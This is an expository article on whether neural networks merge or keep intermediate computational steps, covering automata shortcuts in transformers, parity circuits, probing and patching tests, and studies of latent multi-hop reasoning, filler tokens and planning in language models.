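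Networks normally apply a nonlinear function between layers, which blocks this merger. But max(0, s) is simply s when s is not negative, so a neuron whose sum never falls below zero acts linearly. Dobler and Lemmerich (2025), in *Linearity-based neural network compression*, use this to shrink networks. If a neuron always outputs v·x + b and a neuron in the next layer gives it the weight w, its contribution there is

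w·(v·x + b) = (w·v)·x + w·b

The next layer can therefore read x directly, and we can delete the neuron.

A neuron is certain to act linearly if its inputs, weights and constant are all non-negative. Dobler and Lemmerich found no such neurons in 61 trained networks. Five of the networks had a total of 18 neurons with non-negative weights and constants, but all 18 were in the first hidden layer, where the inputs could be negative. Dobler and Lemmerich therefore folded neurons that were active on a large share of a data sample, which only approximates the original network.

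Folding also adds connections that skip a layer. Between two layers of 100 units, deleting one neuron removes 201 weights and constants but requires up to 10,000 direct connections. Other neurons deleted from the same layer can share those connections, so the network gets smaller only if at least 50 neurons can be deleted. Most of the 61 networks kept their accuracy when folding reduced them to a quarter of their size, but some lost up to 50 percentage points.

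Neurons that discriminate least are the safest to fold. If a neuron is active on every input, its threshold never affects its output. But when a neuron is silent on only 5 per cent of inputs, each silence carries log2(20), or about 4.3 bits, of information, and folding removes the threshold that produced it. The good results suggest that either later layers made little use of such silences or many of the networks were larger than their tasks required.

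### Decision trees that run every test at once

A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each result determines the next test. A small tree for the eight objects might first test whether the object barks. If it does, the tree tests for fur, which separates the dog from the plastic toy. If it doesn't, the tree tests for moist skin, which identifies the frog.

We can turn any such tree into a network in three stages.

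1. One unit for each test applies that test to the input, whether or not the tree would have reached it.
2. One unit for each endpoint of the tree checks the answers on the path to it. It gives a weight of 1 to tests that must succeed and −1 to tests that must fail, and its threshold is the number that must succeed.
3. One unit for each category fires if any of the endpoints for that category does.

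For the frog, moist skin has a weight of 1, barking has a weight of −1, and the threshold is 1. The idea was already familiar when Brent (1991) analysed the complexity of building networks from trees.

A tree ten tests deep can contain 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 different tests, but it uses only ten of them on any one input. The network runs all 1,023 at once and then needs up to 1,024 endpoint units to combine the results, so it takes fewer steps but does far more computation. The conversion also works only if every test can run on the original input, because a test that needs a number calculated in an earlier step must run after that step.

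Each test still checks for the same feature, but passing it no longer implies the same thing. In the tree, the fur test runs only on things that bark, so passing it implies "dog". In the network, the cat and the horse also pass the test, so passing it implies only "fur", and the endpoint unit has to combine this result with others to identify a dog. Similarly, if the tenth stage of the face-detection cascade ran on every window from the start, passing it would no longer imply that a window had passed the first nine.

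### What parity costs

How much work a merger saves or adds depends on the available units. Parity, the task of determining whether an odd number of n inputs are on, is a clear example. A step-by-step procedure needs to store only whether the count so far is odd or even, and it switches between the two whenever it reads an input that is on.

Suppose we want to detect whether an odd number of n inputs are on, using one layer of "and" units followed by a single "or". Each "and" unit can check that an input is on or that it is off. If a unit ignored an input, it would fire for both an odd pattern and an even one, and the "or" would give the wrong answer for the even one. Each unit must therefore check all n inputs, so it fires for only one pattern. Half of the 2^n patterns are odd, so we need 2^(n−1) "and" units.

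Threshold units are much cheaper. Let T_k fire when at least k inputs are on, and compute

T_1 − T_2 + T_3 − T_4 + …

If five inputs are on, the first five units fire, and adding their outputs with alternating signs gives 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. If an even number of inputs are on, the result is 0. For n inputs, this takes n threshold units and one more to compute the sum. A single unit with a wave-shaped response can replace all of these, since sin²(πs/2) is 1 when s, the number of inputs that are on, is odd and 0 when it is even.

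| Kind of unit | Layers for 100 inputs | Units for 10 inputs | Units for 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" units and one "or" | 2 | 513 | about 6 × 10^29 |
| Threshold units | 2 | 11 | 101 |
| XOR units with two inputs each | 7 | 9 | 99 |
| One unit with a wave-shaped response | 1 | 1 | 1 |

More layers of "and" and "or" help, but a circuit with a fixed number of layers still cannot compute the parity of n bits unless its size grows faster than any power of n. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) cites a 1984 proof of this.

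These networks give the same answer for every input but have different intermediate variables. Merging the steps replaces "odd so far" with "at least k are on", which the threshold units represent and the step-by-step procedure never computes.

### Shortcuts through a chain of states

The parity procedure is a simple automaton, a system with a fixed set of states that moves to a new state with each input:

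q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t)

where q_t is the state after input t, σ_t is that input, and δ is the rule for moving. An automaton seems to need one step per input, because each state depends on the one before. Yet a transformer may have only a dozen layers and still handle sequences of hundreds of tokens. Liu and colleagues asked how it could follow an automaton for longer than it has layers. They call a solution a shortcut if the number of layers it needs grows more slowly than the number of inputs.

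The basic shortcut combines changes instead of states. For example, suppose a walker is on one of three squares in a row, with a wall at each end. R moves the walker one square to the right and L moves it one square to the left, unless a wall is in the way.

| Moves | From square 1 | From square 2 | From square 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| L | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| R, then L | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| R, then R | 3 | 3 | 3 |
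| R, L, R, R | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If the walker starts on square 1 and the moves are R, L, R, R, the step-by-step procedure gives squares 2, 1, 2 and 3. The shortcut works out "R, then L" and "R, then R" at the same time. The result for each pair is a row that lists where those moves lead from every possible starting square, rather than a single position. The shortcut then combines the two rows and never works out where the walker is after the third move.

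With 64 inputs, the first round combines them into 32 pairs, and further rounds leave 16, 8, 4, 2 and finally 1, so six rounds replace 64 steps. Someone who knew the starting state could get the states after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 inputs directly from these combined changes. The other 57 intermediate states would need further combinations that aren't used to calculate the final state.

Liu and colleagues proved four main results about such shortcuts:

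- A transformer can follow any automaton with Q states for T inputs in log2 T layers, rounded up. The width of its layers grows only as Q².
- For a large class of automata, called solvable, the number of layers need not grow with T at all. A theorem of Krohn and Rhodes from 1965 breaks these automata into counters that start again after reaching a fixed number and memory units that hold the last value written to them. One transformer layer can imitate either part.
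- For a walker between two walls, two layers are enough, however long the row or the sequence. The first adds up the moves, and the second finds the last time the walker was at a wall and counts from there.
- For automata that are not solvable, no fixed number of layers will do for all lengths, if the width grows only as a power of T and the numbers have limited precision. This holds unless two classes of circuits, TC⁰ and NC¹, are the same, which was an open question when they wrote.

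One automaton that is not solvable tracks the order of five objects, and its inputs can produce every reordering that takes an even number of swaps. It has 60 states, one for each reachable order. The proofs for solvable automata guarantee that few layers are enough, but the width those layers need can grow extremely fast with the number of states.

### What trained transformers learned

The proofs show that suitable weights exist. To see whether training would find them, Liu and colleagues trained transformers with 1 to 16 layers to follow 19 automata for 100 inputs. They used at most about 5 million sequences per task, far too few to memorise the possibilities. These are the best accuracies from 20 training runs, averaged over all positions in new sequences:

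| Automaton | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker on nine squares | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity | 99.8% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| All orders of four objects | 17.6% | 27.1% | 72.5% | 99.9% |
| Even reorderings of five objects | 23.1% | 46.7% | 100% | 100% |
| All orders of five objects | 11.8% | 19.7% | 51.8% | 99.9% |

For each of the 19 automata, networks of some depth exceeded 99 per cent accuracy. No network had close to 100 layers, so none could have used a separate layer for each input. But training was unreliable. With eight layers, the median run on parity reached only 84.9 per cent.

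The results fit the theory only loosely. The permutations of four objects form a solvable automaton and the even permutations of five do not, yet the networks needed more layers for the four objects. Liu and colleagues point out that the larger, five-object automaton also gives the network more informative labels to learn from. They don't claim that the networks use the constructions in the proofs, although some attention heads in the walker networks picked out the most recent contact with a wall.

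Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained small language models, mostly Pythia and GPT-2, to track the order of three or five objects through up to 100 reorderings. They then changed the first reordering and restored the original activity for a growing stretch of the sequence, one layer at a time. The stretch that matters should grow by one position per layer if the model works step by step, and double with each layer if it combines reorderings in pairs. They found the doubling pattern and no evidence of step-by-step simulation. The accuracy of linear probes for the current order also rose roughly exponentially with depth.

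Some of the models added a second shortcut. They first computed whether the total number of swaps was odd or even, which rules out half of the possible orders, and then combined changes to identify the correct order among those left. Sometimes the order of the training data alone determined which method a model learned. Li and colleagues caution that a model could show these patterns without using exactly the algorithm that predicts them. Still, the patterns are good evidence against the model having a unit for each successive state.

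### Failures on unfamiliar inputs

A shortcut that is exactly right in theory can still fail after training, because it depends on intermediate variables that the step-by-step procedure doesn't have. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on parity with sequences of 40 inputs, each equally likely to be on or off. When they tested the networks on other sequences, accuracy fell as the share of inputs that were on moved away from one half.

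Liu and colleagues propose that the networks count the inputs that are on and then look up whether that count is odd. "Odd so far" and "even so far" both occur constantly in training, but some counts hardly ever do. With 40 fair coin tosses, a count of 36 or more comes up about once in 11 million sequences. If nine inputs in ten are on, 36 is the average. A network that learned the answer for each count separately from fair tosses can't be expected to get 36 right. When Liu and colleagues sorted the errors by count, accuracy was worse for counts that were rare in training. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) repeats this explanation.

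Accuracy also dropped sharply on sequences longer than those in training. Shifting the position labels at random during training helped but did not remove the problem. Li and colleagues saw a similar drop in their models. Some of those models had learned to use whether the number of swaps was odd or even. They still got this right at lengths where they got the full order wrong, as we would expect if they compute it separately from the rest of the order.

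An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its state after each input, made no errors in Liu and colleagues' tests with changed proportions and longer sequences. They also made a transformer work this way by having it output each state before processing the next input and biasing its attention towards recent tokens. It then passed the same tests, but it had to run once per input and so lost the speed of the shortcut. Outputting the states without the bias did not improve its performance on longer sequences, presumably because the network could continue counting and not use those outputs.

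The pattern of these errors can reveal which variable a network computes, even without examining its internal units. A network that counts and one that tracks "odd" and "even" give the same answers on familiar inputs but different answers when the count is unusual.

### What counts as one step

Whether a system has merged two steps depends on what we treat as a unit. Liu and colleagues' construction computes parity in one transformer layer. Attention adds up all the inputs, and a feedforward network finds the remainder when the sum is divided by two. In their proof, this network has 800 hidden units for 100 inputs. The computation is one step if we count layers, but several if we count threshold units.

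The same question arises for neurons. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained artificial networks to predict, to the millisecond, when a simulated neuron would fire. For a simple model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold, a network with one hidden unit was enough. They then simulated a pyramidal cell from layer 5 of a rat's cortex, including its branching dendrites and the currents that flow through them. The network that matched this cell well had seven layers with 128 channels each. *In the Spotlight*, a summary from ELSC, the Hebrew University's brain research centre, equates one cortical neuron with about 600 to 900 classical artificial ones.

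The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers and identifies the cell's NMDA receptors as the main cause. The current through these receptors depends on the voltage around them, so the effect of one input depends on the activity of its neighbours on the same branch. When the researchers removed these receptors from the simulation, a network with one hidden layer was enough.

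These figures don't mean that the neuron makes seven discriminations in a row. Beniaguev and colleagues searched for a network that fitted, but did not prove that a smaller one couldn't. The number of layers also depends on the kind of network, since fully connected networks failed in every arrangement they tried. Some of the layers may serve mainly to reproduce the timing of the cell's response. The cell was itself a detailed simulation. Still, the comparison with the simple model neuron is strong evidence that a cortical neuron can do more than compare a weighted sum with a threshold.

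Such a neuron might therefore merge discriminations that a threshold unit cannot. Suppose one branch responds to fur without moist skin, another responds to moist skin without fur, and the cell body fires when either branch is active and the object barks. The neuron computes the XOR and the "and" in one step if we treat it as a single unit, and no unit represents the intermediate result. If we treat the branches as units, the computation takes two steps, and the branches' activity represents the intermediate result.

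## Whether trained networks keep the intermediate steps

The last section showed how a network could merge several steps into one. Testing whether a trained network has done this is easiest for tasks with a known intermediate variable, a quantity that a step-by-step procedure computes before reaching its answer.

### A test with three outcomes

The test combines probing and patching:

1. Train a probe to predict the intermediate variable from the network's activity.
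2. Replace the activity that carries the variable with activity from an input on which the variable has a different value.
3. Check whether the network now gives the answer that the step-by-step procedure would give for the new value.

The answer has to change to the right alternative, because almost any damage to a network can change the answer.

Suppose the task is to decide whether exactly one of x and y is true and z is true as well. The intermediate variable is "exactly one of x and y". Three small networks all get the answer right:

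- The stepwise network computes d1 = max(0, x − y) and d2 = max(0, y − x), and then max(0, d1 + d2 + z − 1).
- The merged network computes e1 = max(0, x − y + z − 1) and e2 = max(0, y − x + z − 1), and adds them. Each of these units checks all three inputs at once.
- The bypassing network has all four units, but its output reads only e1 and e2.

When x and z are true and y is false, all three networks output 1. We now set d1 and d2 to 0, their values when x and y are both true.

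| Network | Accuracy of a linear probe on the middle units | Output after the change | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 100% | 0 | Represented and used |
| Bypassing | 100% | 1 | Represented but bypassed |
| Merged | 75% | No d1 or d2 to change | Not found |

A probe that guessed would be right 50 per cent of the time. The probe does better on the merged network because the network's answer gives some information about x and y. If e1 or e2 is active, exactly one of x and y must be true, but when z is false both units are inactive whatever x and y are. A probe can therefore beat chance on a variable that the network never computes.

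Failing to find a variable doesn't prove that it is absent. The network may encode it in a form that the probe can't read, or at a layer or token that the researcher didn't examine. In *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) probed three language models for the answers to multiple-choice questions, and they make this point about their own results. Accuracy near the baseline shows only that the probe did not recover the answer with that prompt at that position.

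### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model answered "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital. Together, the Texas and capital features promote "Austin". The graph also contains an edge that skips Texas and connects Dallas to the features that promote "Austin".

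To test the Texas step, the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for another place, which they had found with a similar prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives these results:

| Features activated instead of Texas | Strength | Top answer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 2× | Sacramento | 97% |
| Georgia | 2× | Atlanta | 78% |
| British Columbia | 8× | Victoria | 92% |
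| China | 8× | Beijing | 66% |
| Byzantine Empire | 8× | Constantinople | 93% |

Each answer is the capital of the substituted place, so the model represents the state and uses it. Substituting places that are not US states took a stronger intervention, which suggests that they fit less naturally into the circuit.

The swap is weak evidence about the direct path, however. Suppose "Austin" gets a score of 3 by way of Texas and 1 directly from Dallas. Replacing Texas with California would give "Sacramento" 3 and leave "Austin" with 1, so the model would output "Sacramento" even though a quarter of the original support for "Austin" had bypassed Texas. The actual intervention was stronger, setting the Texas features to minus twice their usual activity. In the example, this would lower the score for "Austin" to −6 + 1 = −5 and hide the direct path completely. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that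 two-step reasoning "coexists alongside" shortcut reasoning here, which fits both the graph and the swap.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" also reports that its method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, so the Dallas case shows that a language model can keep an intermediate step, but not that it usually does.

### Questions without a memorised answer

A model may have read many sentences that mention both Dallas and Austin. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts to rule out help from such sentences, then asked questions that required combining two facts. The models failed when both facts were invented but could succeed when one was invented and the other was real. Success in the mixed case is strong evidence of reasoning, because no text could have linked the two facts.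 The failures are harder to interpret, since models may store facts from a short final round of training differently from facts learned throughout training.

In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt (2026) asked models questions that combine real facts in unlikely ways, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The models had to answer immediately, without writing out any steps. Greenblatt chose question types where always giving the most common answer would be right less than 5 per cent of the time. Greenblatt also avoided phrases like "17th US president", which is so familiar that it is almost a name for Andrew Johnson and would let the model skip a step.

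| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

Every model was at or near chance on four steps. The figures for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with the numbers 1 to 300 added after the question. Without this filler, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 and 18 per cent. Its scores are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning, so it may occasionally have used hidden reasoning.

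Recalling the facts seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When the prompt contained look-up tables for every step and repeated them along with the question, Claude Opus 4.5 answered all the two- and three-step questions and over 75 per cent of the four-step ones. Stronger models have since appeared, and Greenblatt expected performance to keep improving.

High scores on these questions are good indirect evidence that a model represents the intermediate fact. It could in principle answer correctly without doing so, using a single look-up table from people to elements. But that table would need a separate entry for every combination, and a model has little chance to learn entries for combinations that hardly ever occur in text.

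### Numbers hidden behind dots

Filler tokens such as dots carry no information, yet surprisingly they help. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) looked for intermediate results at the filler tokens in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. They used the logit lens, a probe-like method that needs no training because it applies a model's own final readout to activity from earlier layers.

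One task was to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, and add them. The first number was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, both numbers were still readable but the sum was missing, so the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

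To test whether the models used this information, Brauer and colleagues copied the stored activity at the filler tokens from one question to another, using 500 pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from 96th place to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and it became the model's answer in 13 per cent of cases. They repeated the experiment with systems of equations, where the model had to calculate the intermediate value rather than recall it. Copying the activity changed 35 per cent of the answers, but only 6 per cent changed to the other question's answer.

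Most of the swaps failed the strict form of the test. The rise in rank still shows that the models use the information in the filler tokens, since random damage would not favour one particular answer. The effect is probably weak because the answer also draws on the original question, which the transplant leaves in place. In DeepSeek V3, at the layer where attention from the answer to the question normally peaks, that attention was still 3 or 4 per cent with filler, down from 16 per cent without it.

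Language models probably also get some two-step questions wrong because the first step finishes too late for the layers that perform the second. According to Brauer and colleagues, earlier work by Biran and others found that models identify the intermediate entity in early layers and take the second step in later ones. Copying activity from a late layer back to an earlier one corrected up to 66 per cent of wrong answers.

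### Four ways to track an order

When a task has many steps, researchers can also ask which intermediate variables a network keeps. Li and colleagues, whose models tracked the order of three or five objects, compared their results with the predictions of four algorithms:

| Algorithm | What the layers compute | How a probe for the current order should improve with depth |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | One more state per layer | Steadily |
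| Parallel | Everything within a fixed number of layers | All at once |
| Associative | Combined reorderings over stretches that double in length | Exponentially |
| Parity-associative | Whether the number of swaps is odd or even, then the rest as in the associative algorithm | Exponentially, with odd or even readable much earlier |

These models followed either the associative or the parity-associative pattern, not the sequential one. They also did not match the parallel algorithm, although in theory a fixed number of layers would be enough for three objects.

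The two groups gave different results for parity, which is whether the number of swaps is odd or even. In the parity-associative models, linear probes could read parity from the middle layers, and patching those layers could make a model give an order that was wrong specifically in its parity. These models therefore represent parity and use it. In the associative models, linear probes found parity only in the last layer or not at all. Yet these models gave the correct order, which determines parity, so the information must have been there in a form that a linear probe can't read.

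Earlier training affected which algorithm a model learned. Models first trained to predict "odd or even" later learned the parity-associative algorithm, while models first trained to predict the next item in artificial documents always learned the associative one.

### Reasoning in hidden states

Some models reason before they answer by feeding their own activity back in for a fixed number of hidden steps, without writing anything down. The CODI method trains a single network both to write out its reasoning and to use hidden steps instead, and pushes the network's activity just before the answer to be the same in both cases.

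Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a three-layer CODI model on chains of calculations:

s_1 = x_1

s_t = s_(t−1)·x_t + 1 (mod 50)

where "mod 50" means the remainder after division by 50. For the inputs 6, 9 and 4, for example, s_2 is 55 mod 50 = 5, and the answer s_3 is 21. The model had six hidden steps.

With two updates, as in this example, s_2 was readable at all six hidden steps. To see where the model used it, Liang and Pan changed x_2 and then restored the original activity at one position at a time. Restoring it at the marker before the hidden steps corrected every answer. Restoring it at the first hidden step corrected about 80 per cent, at the second up to about 70 per cent, and at later steps none. The model therefore seems to use s_2 at some positions and bypass it at others.

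In a second experiment, the answer could draw on only one of the hidden steps, and any one of the first four was enough to recover most of the accuracy. The third and fourth steps can therefore supply s_2 when the others are blocked, even though patching them alone had no effect. In this they resemble the backup units that ablation misses. Neither experiment showed any use for the fifth and sixth steps.

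With three updates, the model formed both intermediate states, s_2 and s_3. With four or more, only the last intermediate state, or sometimes the last two, remained readable. This held with 31 updates, and giving the model up to 20 hidden steps did not reliably restore the earlier states. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), which intervened on the hidden steps of CODI and a similar method called Coconut, also recommends shaping where models write information rather than only adding steps.

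The model did not keep a readable record of each state, but the earlier inputs still had some effect. When Liang and Pan changed one of these inputs, restoring activity at certain hidden steps corrected some of the answers. It corrected more of them when the changed input came late in the chain.

### Why some chains allow compression

Liang and Pan explain the loss of early states by the arithmetic of the task. Suppose that x_t is 10. Then s_t can only be 1, 11, 21, 31 or 41, because 10·s mod 50 depends only on the remainder when s is divided by 5. Fifty possible states have become five, and the differences within each group no longer matter. In general, an update merges states in groups of

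d = gcd(x_t, 50)

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Of the 49 possible inputs, 29 share a factor with 50 and so lose information. In a long chain, an average of only 20/29, or about 0.7, updates follow the last lossy one. A model can therefore often predict the answer from a rough summary of the past and the last few inputs.

If the modulus is a prime such as 41, no input from 1 to 40 shares a factor with it, so every update is one-to-one and every earlier state still affects the result. With prime moduli, the model's accuracy fell sharply and even the last intermediate state was no longer readable. Liang and Pan found the same pattern in a task without arithmetic, where they could choose how many updates were one-to-one.

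This is good evidence that lossy updates make the task easier, but the average of 0.7 overstates how quickly early states become irrelevant. Of the 29 lossy inputs, 20 merge states only in pairs, which removes 1 of the state's 5.6 bits. An early state becomes irrelevant only when the product of the inputs after it is divisible by 50, which takes about ten updates on average. The explanation therefore fits chains of 31 updates better than chains of four.

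One-to-one updates also don't rule out every shortcut, because a model can still combine several updates into one. Li and colleagues' models learned to do this with reorderings of objects, which are one-to-one. Updates with a prime modulus can be combined too, just as layers that only form weighted sums can. Multiplying by a and adding b, and then multiplying by a′ and adding b′, is the same as multiplying by a′a and adding a′b + b′. The theory explains why the CODI model couldn't ignore earlier updates, but not why it failed to combine them. Li and colleagues' models were larger and were trained on the correct state after every reordering, which may be why they succeeded.

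### Taking the written steps away

Developers can also train a model with written steps and then remove the steps. An early version trained one model to imitate the internal activity of another that wrote its steps. According to *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), this method raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy at multiplying two five-digit numbers without written steps from 2 to 96 per cent.

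Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, studied a training method that starts with written intermediate steps and deletes a few more of their tokens in each round, until only the question and answer remain. With this method, a two-layer transformer learned to multiply four-digit numbers perfectly. When trained only on questions and answers, the same kind of network scored below 1 per cent accuracy, as did a 12-layer version.

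For 12 × 34, the written steps were 48 (12 × 4), 360 (12 × 30) and their sum, 408. The trained network seems to work with different quantities. In its first layer, attention picks out pairs of single digits and stores information about their products at earlier tokens, and the second layer retrieves the pairs needed for each digit of the answer. A probe could also recover a running value for each position,

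ĉ_k = s_k + r_(k−1)

where s_k is the sum of the digit products that belong at position k, and r_(k−1) is the amount carried from the position before. In the example, the tens position has 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 and nothing carried, so ĉ is 10. The network should write 0 and carry 1. Probes recovered this value much less accurately from the network with ordinary training.

The network has therefore kept intermediate variables, but not simply the ones in the written steps. Someone who probed only for 48 and 360 might wrongly conclude that it had merged the whole calculation. The evidence that it uses ĉ comes from its attention patterns and from how its answers respond to changed digits. Replacing ĉ itself would be a more direct test. Bai and colleagues also trained a network without written steps but added a penalty whenever a linear probe failed to predict the running sum. This network learned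 to multiply perfectly, so having the running sum in readable form evidently helps a network learn the task.

### Planning a later word

An intermediate variable can also be a word that the model hasn't written yet. To continue "Someone who handles financial records is", a model must choose between "a" and "an" before it reaches "accountant". In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count this as planning only if a representation of the later word causes the model both to write that word and to prepare for it. Being able to decode the later word is not enough, because a probe could also predict the future output of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, which doesn't need to plan.

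The Qwen-3 models tested had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a". Larger models correctly chose "an" more often, but only the largest did so in more than 80 per cent of cases. In that model, features for "accountant" activated features that promote "an". Setting the features for the planned word to zero made "an" less likely, and multiplying them by five helped models that had chosen the wrong article, including those with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

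When the correct word was "a", about as many planning features were active, but changing them had almost no effect. Since "a" is much more common, the models could choose it by default. They therefore use planning features mainly when the correct word is not the default.

Planning further ahead was rarer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", activated features for "rabbit" before beginning the next line. When they suppressed these features, the line ended with "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit". They found such features in about half of the poems they examined. In the larger Qwen-3 models, changing the features for a rhyme changed the final sound in about 40 per cent of cases. The earlier words of the line also changed, but they did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach.

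Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary training does little to reward models for preparing for later words. If a model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies "an" before the next prediction, so the mistake doesn't affect the text that follows. A model that learns from its own output has to continue from its mistakes, so its training may reward planning more.
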